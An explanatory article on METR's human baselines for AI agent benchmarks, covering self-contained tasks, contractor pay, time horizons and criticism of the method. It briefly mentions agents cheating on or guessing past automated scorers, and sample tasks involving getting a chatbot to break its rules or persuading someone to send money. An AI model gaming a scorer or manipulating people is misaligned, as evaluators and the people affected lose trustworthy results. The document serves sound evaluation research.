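# Low-context contractor baselines in AI agent benchmarks: self-contained tasks, skilled human baseliners and what their times show

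## What is a low-context contractor baseline?

A low-context contractor baseline is a recorded attempt at an AI benchmark task by someone who has the relevant skills but has never seen the project. The record shows how long the attempt took and its result. Evaluators use these attempts to rate a task's difficulty in hours of human work, and then to find how long tasks have to be before an AI system starts to fail at them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the method prominent, and its chart of AI progress is based largely on these attempts. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed to beat one another's scores on the chart, and investors study it for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

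### Agents and their success rates

The systems tested are agents. A language model by itself only produces text, and it becomes an agent when software called a scaffold lets it use tools and see the results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind the chart, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models in a basic scaffold. The model writes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Each result therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so METR ran it in a somewhat different scaffold.

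An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for AI agents, each with instructions, starting materials and a rule for scoring the outcome. In one of METR's tasks, the agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In another, it has to write a version of a financial testing program that runs thirty times as fast.

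An agent's success rate, the share of tasks it solved, is hard to interpret without some human reference. Kwa and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, on three sets of tasks. It averaged 100% on single-step questions that a skilled person answers in 30 seconds or less, such as which of four files probably contains a password. It averaged 58% on HCAST, a varied set whose tasks take people anything from a minute to 30 hours, and 4% on RE-Bench, a handful of machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Each rate reflects the choice of tasks as much as the model's ability, and the differences between them make sense only when one knows how long the tasks take people.

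Some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, exclude questions that the best models could already answer when the benchmark was built, so a low score is partly a product of the filtering. Models also soon solve nearly everything in a benchmark. Researchers then move on to a harder one, and the two sets of scores have no common unit. No single conventional test is informative about both GPT-2, from 2019, and a 2025 model, so it is difficult to say how much better the newer model is.

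METR introduced its measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, noting that models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. METR attributed this more to agents' trouble stringing many steps together than to a lack of knowledge or skill for single steps. If that is right, a task's length should be a better guide to whether an agent will complete it than the difficulty of any single step.

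Giving the time a task would take a human helps readers interpret an agent's success rate, even if they know nothing about the research involved. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that between March and October 2026 the estimated success rate of its agents on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for those requiring four to eight. But these hours are estimates, which can be badly wrong. A baseline instead records how long a person, called a baseliner, takes to attempt the task. The task length, which serves as the difficulty rating, is usually the average time of the baseliners who succeeded.

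### Context, and three people with the same bug

How long a job takes depends on who does it, including how much context they have. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use to complete a task, but that the task description does not state and most outside experts do not have. People learn it only by working on the particular project or in the particular organization. Facts in the instructions do not count as context, because anyone can read them there, and the ability to read an error message does not count either, because any competent engineer has it.

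The paper's example is a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer, who looks after the code and decides which changes go into it, has seen earlier bugs in the package and can guess at the cause of this one. The maintainer also knows the code well enough to go almost straight to the faulty part. Knowing the organization's priorities helps the maintainer choose between a quick patch and a more thorough repair.

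Now suppose a new hire who programs as well as the maintainer gets the same bug report. The new hire has no memory of earlier bugs and must read a good deal of code just to find where things are. Asking a colleague can shorten some of this, and whatever the new hire learns about the package will make the next bug easier to fix. But this learning is slow, and Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they begin to contribute economic value.

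A freelance contractor who takes on the bug starts out knowing just as little, usually gets less help, and has no later bugs to fix, so the time spent reading the code helps with only one repair. The contractor must also rely on the instructions to choose between a patch and a thorough fix. If the instructions don't specify which is wanted, even an excellent programmer may choose wrongly.

The new hire and the contractor are both low-context, while the maintainer is high-context. These labels don't rank them by skill. METR's contractors are experienced professionals, and Kwa and colleagues think they are likely to be much more skilled than the average software engineer. Their lack of context lengthens an attempt, while their unusual skill shortens it. A baseline is therefore the time a capable person takes on what is effectively their first day, and one can't tell from the definition alone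 whether that is longer or shorter than the time an average employee would take in their usual job.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could complete in two hours. The comparison is not with someone already familiar with the project. METR adds that its task lengths probably overstate how long experts need, because professionals who do equivalent work in their daily jobs know far more about it than METR's contractors do. An agent that completes a 2-hour task has therefore done work that would take a capable newcomer two hours, but it may have saved the project's maintainer much less time.

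### The time horizon, and how people misread it

With a length for every task, METR can describe an agent by a single duration, its time horizon. This is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The evaluator runs the agent on tasks of many lengths, observes how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the predicted rate is 50% (a later section gives the formula). A stricter rate gives a shorter horizon. In the 2025 data, the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

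The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that take people about the same time but can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the remaining tasks.

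The hours on METR's time-horizon chart are hours of human work. They measure how difficult a task is, and METR says the time horizon is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. People often mistake it for that. A typical example is Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, which told readers in May 2026 that AI has been doubling the time it can "stay on task" about every seven months and that some systems now stay on track for nearly an hour.

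An agent may take less or more time on a task than a person does. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions. An agent often writes in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error, and it needs to look up less. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the details of the setup.

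Conversely, an agent can run for a very long time without having a long horizon. If it solves a thousand one-hour math problems in a row, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have split the problems and finished in an hour. A long task, in METR's sense, is hard to split up. A typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

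Equal multiples of human time do not represent equal amounts of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to see how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it climbs fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

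### Where the idea came from

The idea of rating AI by human task time predates METR's chart. Kwa and colleagues trace it to 2020 work by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the computing power needed to match the human brain, and Ajeya Cotra, who drafted a forecast of AI timelines. The "bio-anchors" framework, as it became known, related the computation used to train a model to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks AI would have to perform to transform society. This horizon was an input to a forecast and did not involve timing people.

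In *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo proposed describing a general AI system by the time horizon over which it outperforms most human experts at most tasks. A "one-month AGI", for example, would do better than most knowledgeable people given a month of working hours for the same task. METR describes this proposal, which Ngo called t-AGI, as a forerunner of its own measure.

Ngo's standard would be very hard to test as it stands, because it covers most tasks of every kind and most of the experts in each. METR put a less demanding version into practice in a March 2025 paper. It used only software and research tasks, 170 in total, and required the agent to meet a fixed standard of success only half the time. METR drew on more than 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours, to place very different models on one scale, from GPT-2, with a time horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's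 o3, with one of about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

To turn the thought experiment into a measurement, METR had to decide which people to time. Kwa and colleagues caution that a time horizon is always relative to a field of work, a selection of tasks, and the skill and context of the baseliners. The same caution applies to METR's latest measurements of public models, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than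 at coding.

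## Why are the tasks made self-contained?

METR times people who have never seen the project they are working on, so it uses self-contained tasks, which a qualified outsider can complete from the instructions and materials supplied. METR says it designs them this way to be fair to both agents and people. The design also limits costs, lets METR repeat each test and makes failures easier to interpret, but it leaves out much of what makes ordinary work difficult.

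### The parts of a task

Each task in HCAST, the largest task set in the 2025 paper, has instructions, starter resources and a scoring function. According to Kwa and colleagues, the instructions typically run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and the starter resources are usually code, data and documentation. The scoring function is a program that checks the result and returns a number from 0 to 1. Many tasks return only 0 or 1, and for the others METR sets a minimum score for success. The instructions may also send the worker to the internet, so a self-contained task doesn't have to include everything the worker needs, as long as an outsider can find the rest.

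METR's *Specification*, a guide for task writers, suggests planning a task before building it. Besides the prompt and scoring rules, the plan might outline the steps and likely bottlenecks, and estimate how much time and money a person would need.

Someone who writes a task can easily leave out a fact they take for granted, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the task is self-contained. METR's *Quality Assurance* therefore asks for a trial by someone else who is fairly skilled in the field, knows nothing about the task beyond the prompt and has the same resources as an agent. The trial may reveal a missing file, an unclear instruction or a loophole that allows cheating. If a task is too long for a full trial, the tester can read the instructions, explore the materials and describe a plan, and may get hints or partial solutions. This can catch a missing file, but it is weaker evidence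 than a full trial that an outsider could do the whole task unaided.

Kwa and colleagues report that people completed every task in the 2025 suite at least once. They left these attempts out of the baseline figures because many were by METR's own staff or followed a different procedure. The attempts show that each task is possible, but a METR employee's success is weaker evidence that a stranger would understand the instructions.

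Some tasks still had faults. When METR later expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, it also removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on.

### What the evaluator gains

Suppose the instructions ask for a report "in the usual format", which only the project's staff know. A contractor and an agent would both have to guess, and either could fail despite doing everything else well. If the contractor found an old report and copied its format, the recorded time would include the search, and the task length would partly reflect how hard the old report was to find. If the instructions state the format, neither the contractor nor the agent has to guess it or search for it.

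The comparison can also be unfair in the agent's favor if the model saw the solution during training. METR's *Desiderata*, its guidance on choosing tasks, gives the example of writing a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs. Models have probably trained on Python's public source code, so METR would rather ask for an interpreter for a new, obscure language. METR also keeps most of its tasks private. Even so, its selection of tasks may not be neutral, because it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within a year or two (METR, 2026).

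Self-contained tasks also make it much easier to find people to time. METR wants estimates for coding tasks to assume a decent engineer who knows the language and tools but not the particular codebase. There are many such engineers, but few people know any given codebase, and their knowledge would help only on tasks from that project. Teaching outsiders the project first would be expensive. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate, a month of onboarding (about 160 hours) before a two-hour task would add about $8,000 or more for each person timed.

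The method is expensive even without onboarding. In an interview on the podcast episode *47* (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein estimated that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He thought creating the tasks was even more expensive and difficult.

A real bug needs fixing only once, and whoever fixes it is no longer new to the code. To test many people and agents on the same problem, the evaluator has to give each of them a fresh copy. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, which makes sense only if the task is the same every time. METR therefore advises against asking agents to get ChatGPT to break its own rules, because OpenAI could update the model at any time, and suggests using an open-source model running locally instead. If each agent had to improve its own scaffold, the task would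 differ between agents, so METR prefers to have them all improve the same separate agent.

Eight runs on 170 tasks produce well over a thousand results per agent, far more than anyone would want to grade by hand. A program can grade them, but only against a written standard. An outsider needs that standard too, so making a task self-contained helps make it automatically scorable. A self-contained task can still be hard to score automatically, however. An outsider could create a video game from written instructions, but METR considers this a poor task because a person might have to spend a long time judging the game. It suggests a payment system that has to pass automated tests instead. The scoring must also be hard to fool. An agent could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question about digital evidence, so METR would have it find a random ten-character string.

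If an agent fails because a file is missing, the failure is not evidence about its ability. METR (2024) calls such failures "spurious" when they are easy to fix and do not reflect a real limit on what the model can do. Supplying the necessary facts and having a person check the task prevents many of these failures, though an agent may still fail because of a poor scaffold.

METR advises against making tasks difficult for incidental reasons, but it welcomes mundane problems such as a faulty Python setup, untidy data or unhelpful search results. A capable stranger can overcome these, but can't deduce a preference that the project's staff never wrote down. Similarly, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Bercovich advises task authors for another agent benchmark to write instructions as if for a strong engineer and to let the difficulty come from the problem itself.

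### Why a thousand small problems are not a long task

A task can be self-contained and still have a misleading length. METR's thousand one-hour math problems could be put in a folder with instructions and a scoring program and called a 1,000-hour task. An agent that reliably solved one-hour problems would then appear able to do about six months of full-time work. METR prevents this by requiring each task to be a coherent unit of work that people can't easily split up. This also rules out tasks like searching 10 million words of text for a few hidden details.

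Puzzles can each depend on the one before and still be separate puzzles. For example, the answer to one could be the password that unlocks the instructions for the next, so nobody could do them in parallel. METR accepts tasks made by joining smaller ones, but regards links like this as contrived unless they might occur naturally.

A worker can start a self-contained task without prior knowledge of the project. If the task is long and coherent, such as debugging a complex system, the worker still has to build up that knowledge during the attempt.

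### The three suites

Kwa and colleagues drew the 170 tasks in the 2025 paper from three suites to cover a wide range of lengths. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 of them, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These 97 belong to 46 families of similar tasks, and all can be solved by editing text through a command line. METR expects people with a few years' experience in the field to be able to solve most of them, and did not try to make them as hard as possible.

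RE-Bench contributes seven open-ended machine learning problems. In one, the worker gets a language model with a scrambled version of the part that represents words as numbers, and has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible. In another, the worker has to write faster code for a calculation on a graphics processor.

The other 66 tasks are the single-step questions, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). METR created them because even the shortest HCAST tasks were too hard for early models such as GPT-2. Most are small decisions, such as which file to open or which team should look into an alert. The rest involve filling in a missing word of code or doing arithmetic. METR wrote 71 questions without seeing how any model did on them, then dropped those that more than one baseliner failed.

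The paper gives these examples:

| Human time | What the worker has to do | What the task supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script, a file of commands | Four file names |
| 1 minute | Answer a simple factual question | The question, with Wikipedia to search |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the setup of a molecular simulation | The simulation's input files |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats | Example files that reveal the conversion rules |
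| 8 hours | Make a financial testing tool 30 times faster without losing any functions | The existing tool |

Kwa and colleagues say that tasks shorter than a minute test knowledge useful to a software engineer. A task of about ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step in a real project. A task has to take around an hour before it can be a small project with economic value of its own.

### Rewriting an ordinary request

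People who work together can leave a lot unsaid. Kwa and colleagues reproduce an issue from METR's code repository that consists of a short title and one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Someone on the team would know what this statistical procedure is for, where to find it in the code and what the right weights are.

A simpler, invented example is a request to a member of a company's data team: "The weekly customer export is missing people again. Can you fix it before finance needs it?" Making this request self-contained means spelling out several things that the team member knows and an outsider doesn't.

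| What the insider knows | What a self-contained task supplies | What the worker no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the team's many scripts produces the export | That script, a copy of the database and the faulty export | Find the code and get access to the data |
| The export leaves out closed accounts on purpose | A rule that it must list every open account exactly once | Find out who is really missing |
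| Finance's software rejects the file if the columns change | An instruction to keep the columns as they are | Find out who uses the file and what they need |
| The team will replace the script in the spring | An instruction to repair it with as few changes as possible | Decide how thorough a repair is worthwhile |
| Last time, the script had merged two customers with the same name | Nothing | Nothing, because finding the cause is the point of the task |

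The new instructions might read: "The folder contains a script, a copy of a customer database and the export the script made from it. Some customers are missing from the export. Repair the script so that the export lists every open account exactly once. Do not change the names or order of the columns, and change as little of the script as possible. Submit the repaired script." A scoring program could then run the script on a second database the worker has not seen and compare the export with a correct list.

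Whoever rewrites the request has to decide how much of the insider's knowledge to include. The instructions should explain how closed accounts are treated, because an outsider might reasonably mistake their absence for the fault. They don't need to mention the earlier bug, because a competent programmer can find the cause from the script and the data. An insider who remembers that bug may still finish faster, even though the task is self-contained.

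Rewriting the task also removes most of the circumstances of the original repair. The worker doesn't have to speak to anyone in finance or meet their deadline. The database won't change during the work, and a bad repair does no harm because it doesn't touch the company's real export. The scoring program can check the rows and columns, but not whether a colleague would be happy to maintain the repaired script.

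Reading the added instructions takes time, which matters most when the task is short. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another. Self-contained instructions supply the facts of the project but don't refresh a person's general technical knowledge.

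### The price

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and not all of them result from self-containment. The most obvious is that a program scores every task, which restricts the form solutions can take and tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for sensible value judgments. Automatic scoring was a separate choice, since a person could grade a self-contained task just as well, but more slowly.

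No task involves interacting with other autonomous agents, whether as partners or rivals. This is largely because the tasks are self-contained. A colleague who answers questions is a source of information outside the materials, and might tell one worker more than another. Cost is another reason. METR advises against a task in which the agent persuades someone posing as a crime victim to send money, because a person would have to play the victim in every run.

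The environments are also static, meaning that little changes unless the worker changes it. This is because evaluators isolate the task and want every attempt to run under the same conditions. They could simulate a changing environment, but that often takes a more complicated setup. For example, METR suggests giving an agent the logs from a large company's network and asking when and how an attack happened, instead of having it watch the network for an attack. The agent still has to investigate, but it can no longer stop the attack.

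Very few tasks have serious consequences for a single mistake, and Kwa and colleagues say this is partly to save money on baselines. A contractor who makes an irreversible error in the sixth hour has been paid for six hours without producing the time of a successful run.

The remaining difference is that few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. A self-contained, automatically scored task could require this, since the instructions could set a budget and a program could check that the worker kept to it. But isolating a task removes one common reason resources are scarce at work, which is that other projects need the same machines and people.

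Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites these differences as evidence that many of the tasks are "extremely unrealistic", but credits METR with disclosing them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts more of the blame on mechanical scoring, which favors clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Rein conceded part of this when he told Filan that much of the challenge in the real world is working out what to do. The differences are real, but listing them doesn't show how much they affect agents. METR has tried to measure that effect by scoring its tasks for messiness.

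AI companies can train models on any task that can be scored automatically, and METR says they do so extensively. Models may therefore do better on such tasks in benchmarks than on real work. To avoid overestimating them, METR would have to build automatically scored tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies train on, which it considers hard.

With enough money, an evaluator could undo several of these simplifications by hiring people to grade the results, having an actor play a colleague from a script, and simulating a network under attack. But it could not get baseline times from outsiders on a task that requires years of project history. This may not matter much for short tasks, but METR points out that most work lasting months requires collaboration, which makes it much harder to turn into a self-contained task.

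## Who are the human baseliners, and how are they paid and checked?

METR looks for baseliners who have the skills a task needs and have never seen the project. They need those skills already because an outsider can learn the facts of a project from self-contained instructions, but not how to program.

### Skill without knowledge of the project

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says he wants baseliners with a reasonable amount of expertise, whom one would naturally expect to do the tasks. He rejects timing people picked at random because most people never do this kind of work, so their times would be little help in judging what an agent's success means in practice.

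Skill and context both make a person faster, but they are separate variables. METR once gave contractors some issues from its own code repository, and Kwa and colleagues report that they often didn't know the tools and techniques it used. They asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data files) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a statistical method). Many engineers who have never worked at METR could answer both, so these were gaps in skill. Knowing which of METR's files does the bootstrapping is context. A person can have either without the other:

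| | Knows the tools and methods | Has to look them up |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the code** | Goes to the right file and repairs it | Goes to the right file, then reads about the method |
| **New to the code** | Searches for the right file, then repairs it | Searches for the file and reads about the method |

METR wants to time people who know the methods but are new to the code. Its contractors are unusually skilled, which makes up for some of the time they lose by lacking context. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors. He thinks different conventions for human times, including the choice of skill level, could change the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

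Timing only qualified people can also hide differences in difficulty, because task length counts the hours they spend on the task but not their years of training. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need no longer, although that seems a harder problem. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out and that he hopes task length will then reflect how many actions a task requires, but he called this an open area.

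### The pool

Kwa and colleagues describe the contractors as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, with the software engineers having somewhat more than the others, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, citing the paper that introduced HCAST, adds that 140 people made 563 attempts at its tasks, or about four each. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks.

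METR has also advertised, in a notice titled *Contractor Software Engineers* on the website of Effective Altruism New Zealand. The work is remote and open to people anywhere in the world, who can choose their own hours but must work at least 16 in total. METR assesses applicants on a sample task and doesn't insist on formal credentials. A sample task tests skill more directly than a degree does, though one task can cover only a few of the skills the benchmark requires.

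METR's own employees, rather than contractors, timed the shortest tasks, which are the single-step questions in SWAA. The contractors' usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much overhead for timing a question that takes two seconds to answer. The employees used a web app that started the clock after they had read the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer. They timed each multiple-choice question four times, with one guess allowed, and each fill-in-the-blank question three times.

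### Matching people to tasks

METR tries to give each contractor suitable tasks, but Kwa and colleagues concede that the matching is unlikely to be perfect. The contractors' abilities vary a good deal, and the tasks require many different skills. Witkin quotes the HCAST paper as saying that people sometimes received tasks "only loosely aligned" with their expertise. For example, an excellent security engineer might still have to look up the basics of training a language model.

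A baseliner poorly matched to a task may finish slowly, which makes the task look longer, or may fail, in which case METR excludes the attempt when calculating the task's length. Kwa and colleagues list insufficient expertise among the reasons for failure. Such mismatches should be rarer in ordinary jobs. The HCAST paper notes, in a passage Witkin quotes, that people mostly attempt tasks they and their employers are confident they can do.

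### Pay and its side effects

According to Witkin, METR paid HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. Whoever finished fastest also received their full hourly rate times that average.

If a contractor earns $100 an hour and the average time on a task is four hours, the success bonus is $200 and the speed bonus is $400.

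| Outcome | Wages | Bonuses | Total | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 3 hours, faster than anyone else | $300 | $600 | $900 | $300 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours, but is not the fastest | $400 | $200 | $600 | $150 |
| Succeeds in 6 hours | $600 | $200 | $800 | about $133 |
| Gives up after 4 hours | $400 | $0 | $400 | $100 |

Witkin objects that people paid by the hour earn more by working slowly. Only one person per task could win the speed bonus, so he thinks the average baseliner had a financial reason to take longer. In the example, a contractor with no hope of being fastest earns $200 more by taking six hours instead of four. But their hourly earnings fall, so working slowly makes sense only if they have no other task to move on to. METR also asks baseliners to work as quickly as possible, though an instruction is a weaker incentive than pay.

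Kwa and colleagues were more concerned about people leaving too early. They wanted as many successful attempts as possible, but their payment scheme rewarded quick guesses and early exits. Suppose the contractor in the example is stuck and thinks they have a 10% chance of succeeding after three more hours. Staying would pay $320 on average, or about $107 an hour. If another task usually takes an hour and the contractor has an 80% chance of completing it in that time, switching would pay an average of $140 an hour, even without a speed bonus.

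Guessing can pay even better. If an answer submitted after 15 minutes has a one-in-five chance of being right and, if right, would be the fastest, the contractor earns $25 in wages and an average of $120 in bonuses. The contractor can then start something else.

abstractapplic (2025), who contributed a task to HCAST, concludes in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the baseline times are probably too short, especially for difficult tasks. People could drop a task that was going badly, and most had to stop at around eight hours, so some of the slowest completions are missing. Witkin thinks the times are too long. Both effects could be present, since a person who is sure of succeeding can afford to linger while a person in doubt has reason to leave. The successful times alone don't reveal which effect is larger.

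The seven RE-Bench problems mostly avoid this difficulty. METR used the same pool of baseliners and the same incentives, but gave people a fixed eight hours and told them to get the best score they could.

### What the recordings show

METR records baseliners' screens and audio on HCAST tasks so that reviewers can check for cheating. It discards attempts with problems such as the use of AI tools, which it doesn't allow on these tasks. Reviewers should be able to see a chatbot open in another window, but could easily miss one on a phone.

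Recordings are less helpful for explaining why baseliners quit. Reviewers saw some give up on tasks that seemed well within their abilities. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these people may have been bored or interrupted, but don't know how their quitting affected the remaining times.

Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit took up as much as three-quarters of a short attempt. Five minutes of this overhead would be half of a ten-minute task but only about 1% of an eight-hour one. Subtracting it would shorten the measured times for easy tasks and hardly change those for hard ones, so weaker models' time horizons would fall by a larger factor than stronger models'. Measured progress over this range would therefore look faster.

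Recent practice also affects baseliners' times. Baseliners spent time reminding themselves of technical details, and a specialist who used those details every week would be quicker. This extra time doesn't reflect a lack of context or skill, and neither years of experience nor a university's ranking measures recent practice.

Witkin regards both findings as strong evidence that METR's times are inflated. They are inflated compared with the time a specialist would take on a familiar job, but for a newly hired contractor, reading the instructions and looking things up are part of the job. The review supports Witkin's complaint about describing these as the times that "humans" take, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured the newcomers it set out to time. It was also, as Kwa and colleagues say, a small survey, so it can't give a precise correction for each task.

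### A small sample from METR's own circle

Witkin objects more broadly that METR generalizes from very few people, most of whom its staff already knew. He divides the 286 successful baselines by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three per task. Because 21 of those tasks have no successful baseline, the rest average between three and four, which is still very few. The same people also appear on several tasks.

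Witkin adds, correctly, that METR's confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty in the human times. Kwa and colleagues compute the intervals by resampling task families, tasks and agents' runs, but treat each task's length as known. Proper intervals are possible even when the same people make repeated attempts, though Witkin argues otherwise. A statistician could resample people, keeping each person's attempts together, instead of resampling single attempts. No interval can correct for an unrepresentative group of baseliners, however.

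METR did not comment before the online publication Transformer ran Witkin's essay. Kwa's January 2026 note doesn't mention Witkin but addresses some of the same points. In it, Kwa concedes that METR has few baselines per task and only estimates for some tasks. Cost is one reason. Kwa wrote in a reply to abstractapplic that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining and had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

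Kwa argues that random errors in the baseline times hardly affect the trend. He and his colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the actual spread of baseline times, then recalculated when AI would reach a one-month time horizon. They did this 10,000 times, and the noise made little difference to the result. One lucky or distracted contractor can badly distort the length of a single task, but such errors largely average out over 170 tasks.

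Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the baseliners share. If everyone in METR's pool took twice as long as a typical professional, all the task lengths and time horizons would be double what they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. With a doubling time of seven months, AI would reach each milestone about seven months later than the chart suggests.

Witkin doubts that the error is so uniform. He argues that specialists couldn't finish very short tasks much faster but might finish long ones in far less time. Kwa answers that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or roughly 13 doublings, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the trend. If METR overestimated times for the longest tasks by a factor of two, and for shorter tasks by steadily less, the true span would be about 12 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would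 become about seven and a half.

This defense is weaker for the most recent models. If tasks that METR rates at eight hours really take four, while its one-hour tasks do take one, then the range between them spans two doublings instead of three. The doubling time over that range would be 50% longer than METR calculated. Kwa relays a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their lengths could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

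### Checks by baseliner ability

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on how good the baseliners were. In one check, they included only baseliners whose abilities they were very confident in. In two others, they kept only tasks with at least two baselines, rating each task by its best time in one check and its worst time in the other. They ran these checks on a slightly earlier version of the data and analysis. They report that the results were largely robust, but give no separate figures for the checks.

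The checks make it unlikely that a few weak contractors produced the trend, or that the trend depends on averaging fast and slow people. If slow contractors had inflated the average times on long tasks much more than on short ones, using the best times should have changed the slope noticeably.

These checks can't show how METR's pool compares with the rest of the profession. Even the best of two or three contractors comes from that pool, is new to the project and may be working outside their specialty. METR's staff chose the trusted group by their own judgment. By requiring two baselines, METR also excluded the tasks whose lengths are least certain, many of them long.

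Megan Kinniment told abstractapplic that METR's researchers are most confident that there is some kind of exponential trend on their tasks, less confident in the precise doubling time, and least confident in the exact time horizons.

Witkin went further in the comments on Transformer, telling a reader that the graph shouldn't change anyone's views at all, although he also called it decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering. His objections give good reason to distrust a particular model's time horizon and some reason to doubt the recent doubling time, but they can't explain the whole rise from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, a factor of more than 3,000.

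The reader suggested that Witkin predict how much the times would change with different people and incentives, and that METR or another group then collect those times to test the rest of the disagreement. Witkin replied that he would consider making predictions.

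## Which conditions must match for people and agents to be compared fairly?

A baseline time depends on the conditions of the attempt as well as on the person. METR measures how long people take and how often the agent succeeds. A handicap that slows the people makes the task appear longer, so an agent that completes it gets credit for more hours of human work. If the agent is handicapped instead, it fails more often and its time horizon shrinks.

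### Eight conditions

The mismatches in this table are invented, and most would favor the other side if reversed.

| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Only the people can ask what an unclear sentence means | The agent misreads more tasks and looks worse |
| Files | The agent's folder still contains an old solution | The agent looks better |
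| Tools | The people have to use an unfamiliar editor | The people take longer, so the agent looks better |
| Computing power | The agent's experiments run on a slower processor | The agent completes fewer experiments and looks worse |
| Internet access | Only the people can look things up | The people finish sooner, so the agent looks worse |
| Feedback from the scorer | The people see a score after each try, but the agent submits once | The people can correct their mistakes, so the agent looks worse |
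| Stopping rule | The people have eight hours, but the agent soon reaches its usage limit | The agent fails tasks it might have finished and looks worse |
| Success threshold | The people need full marks, but the agent passes with half | The agent looks better |

Removing a resource from both people and agents can still favor one of them. Without internet access, people lose the documentation they would normally consult, while an agent may have learned much of it in training. The tasks would take people longer and the agent would look better, even though the conditions were identical.

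Agents rely heavily on feedback. Kwa and colleagues found that when models had no tests to run or other easy way to check their work, they often struggled to tell whether a solution was correct. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length involve guessing a hidden function when each query carries a penalty. If people could check their guesses freely on such tasks and agents couldn't, the gap between their results would partly reflect that difference in feedback.

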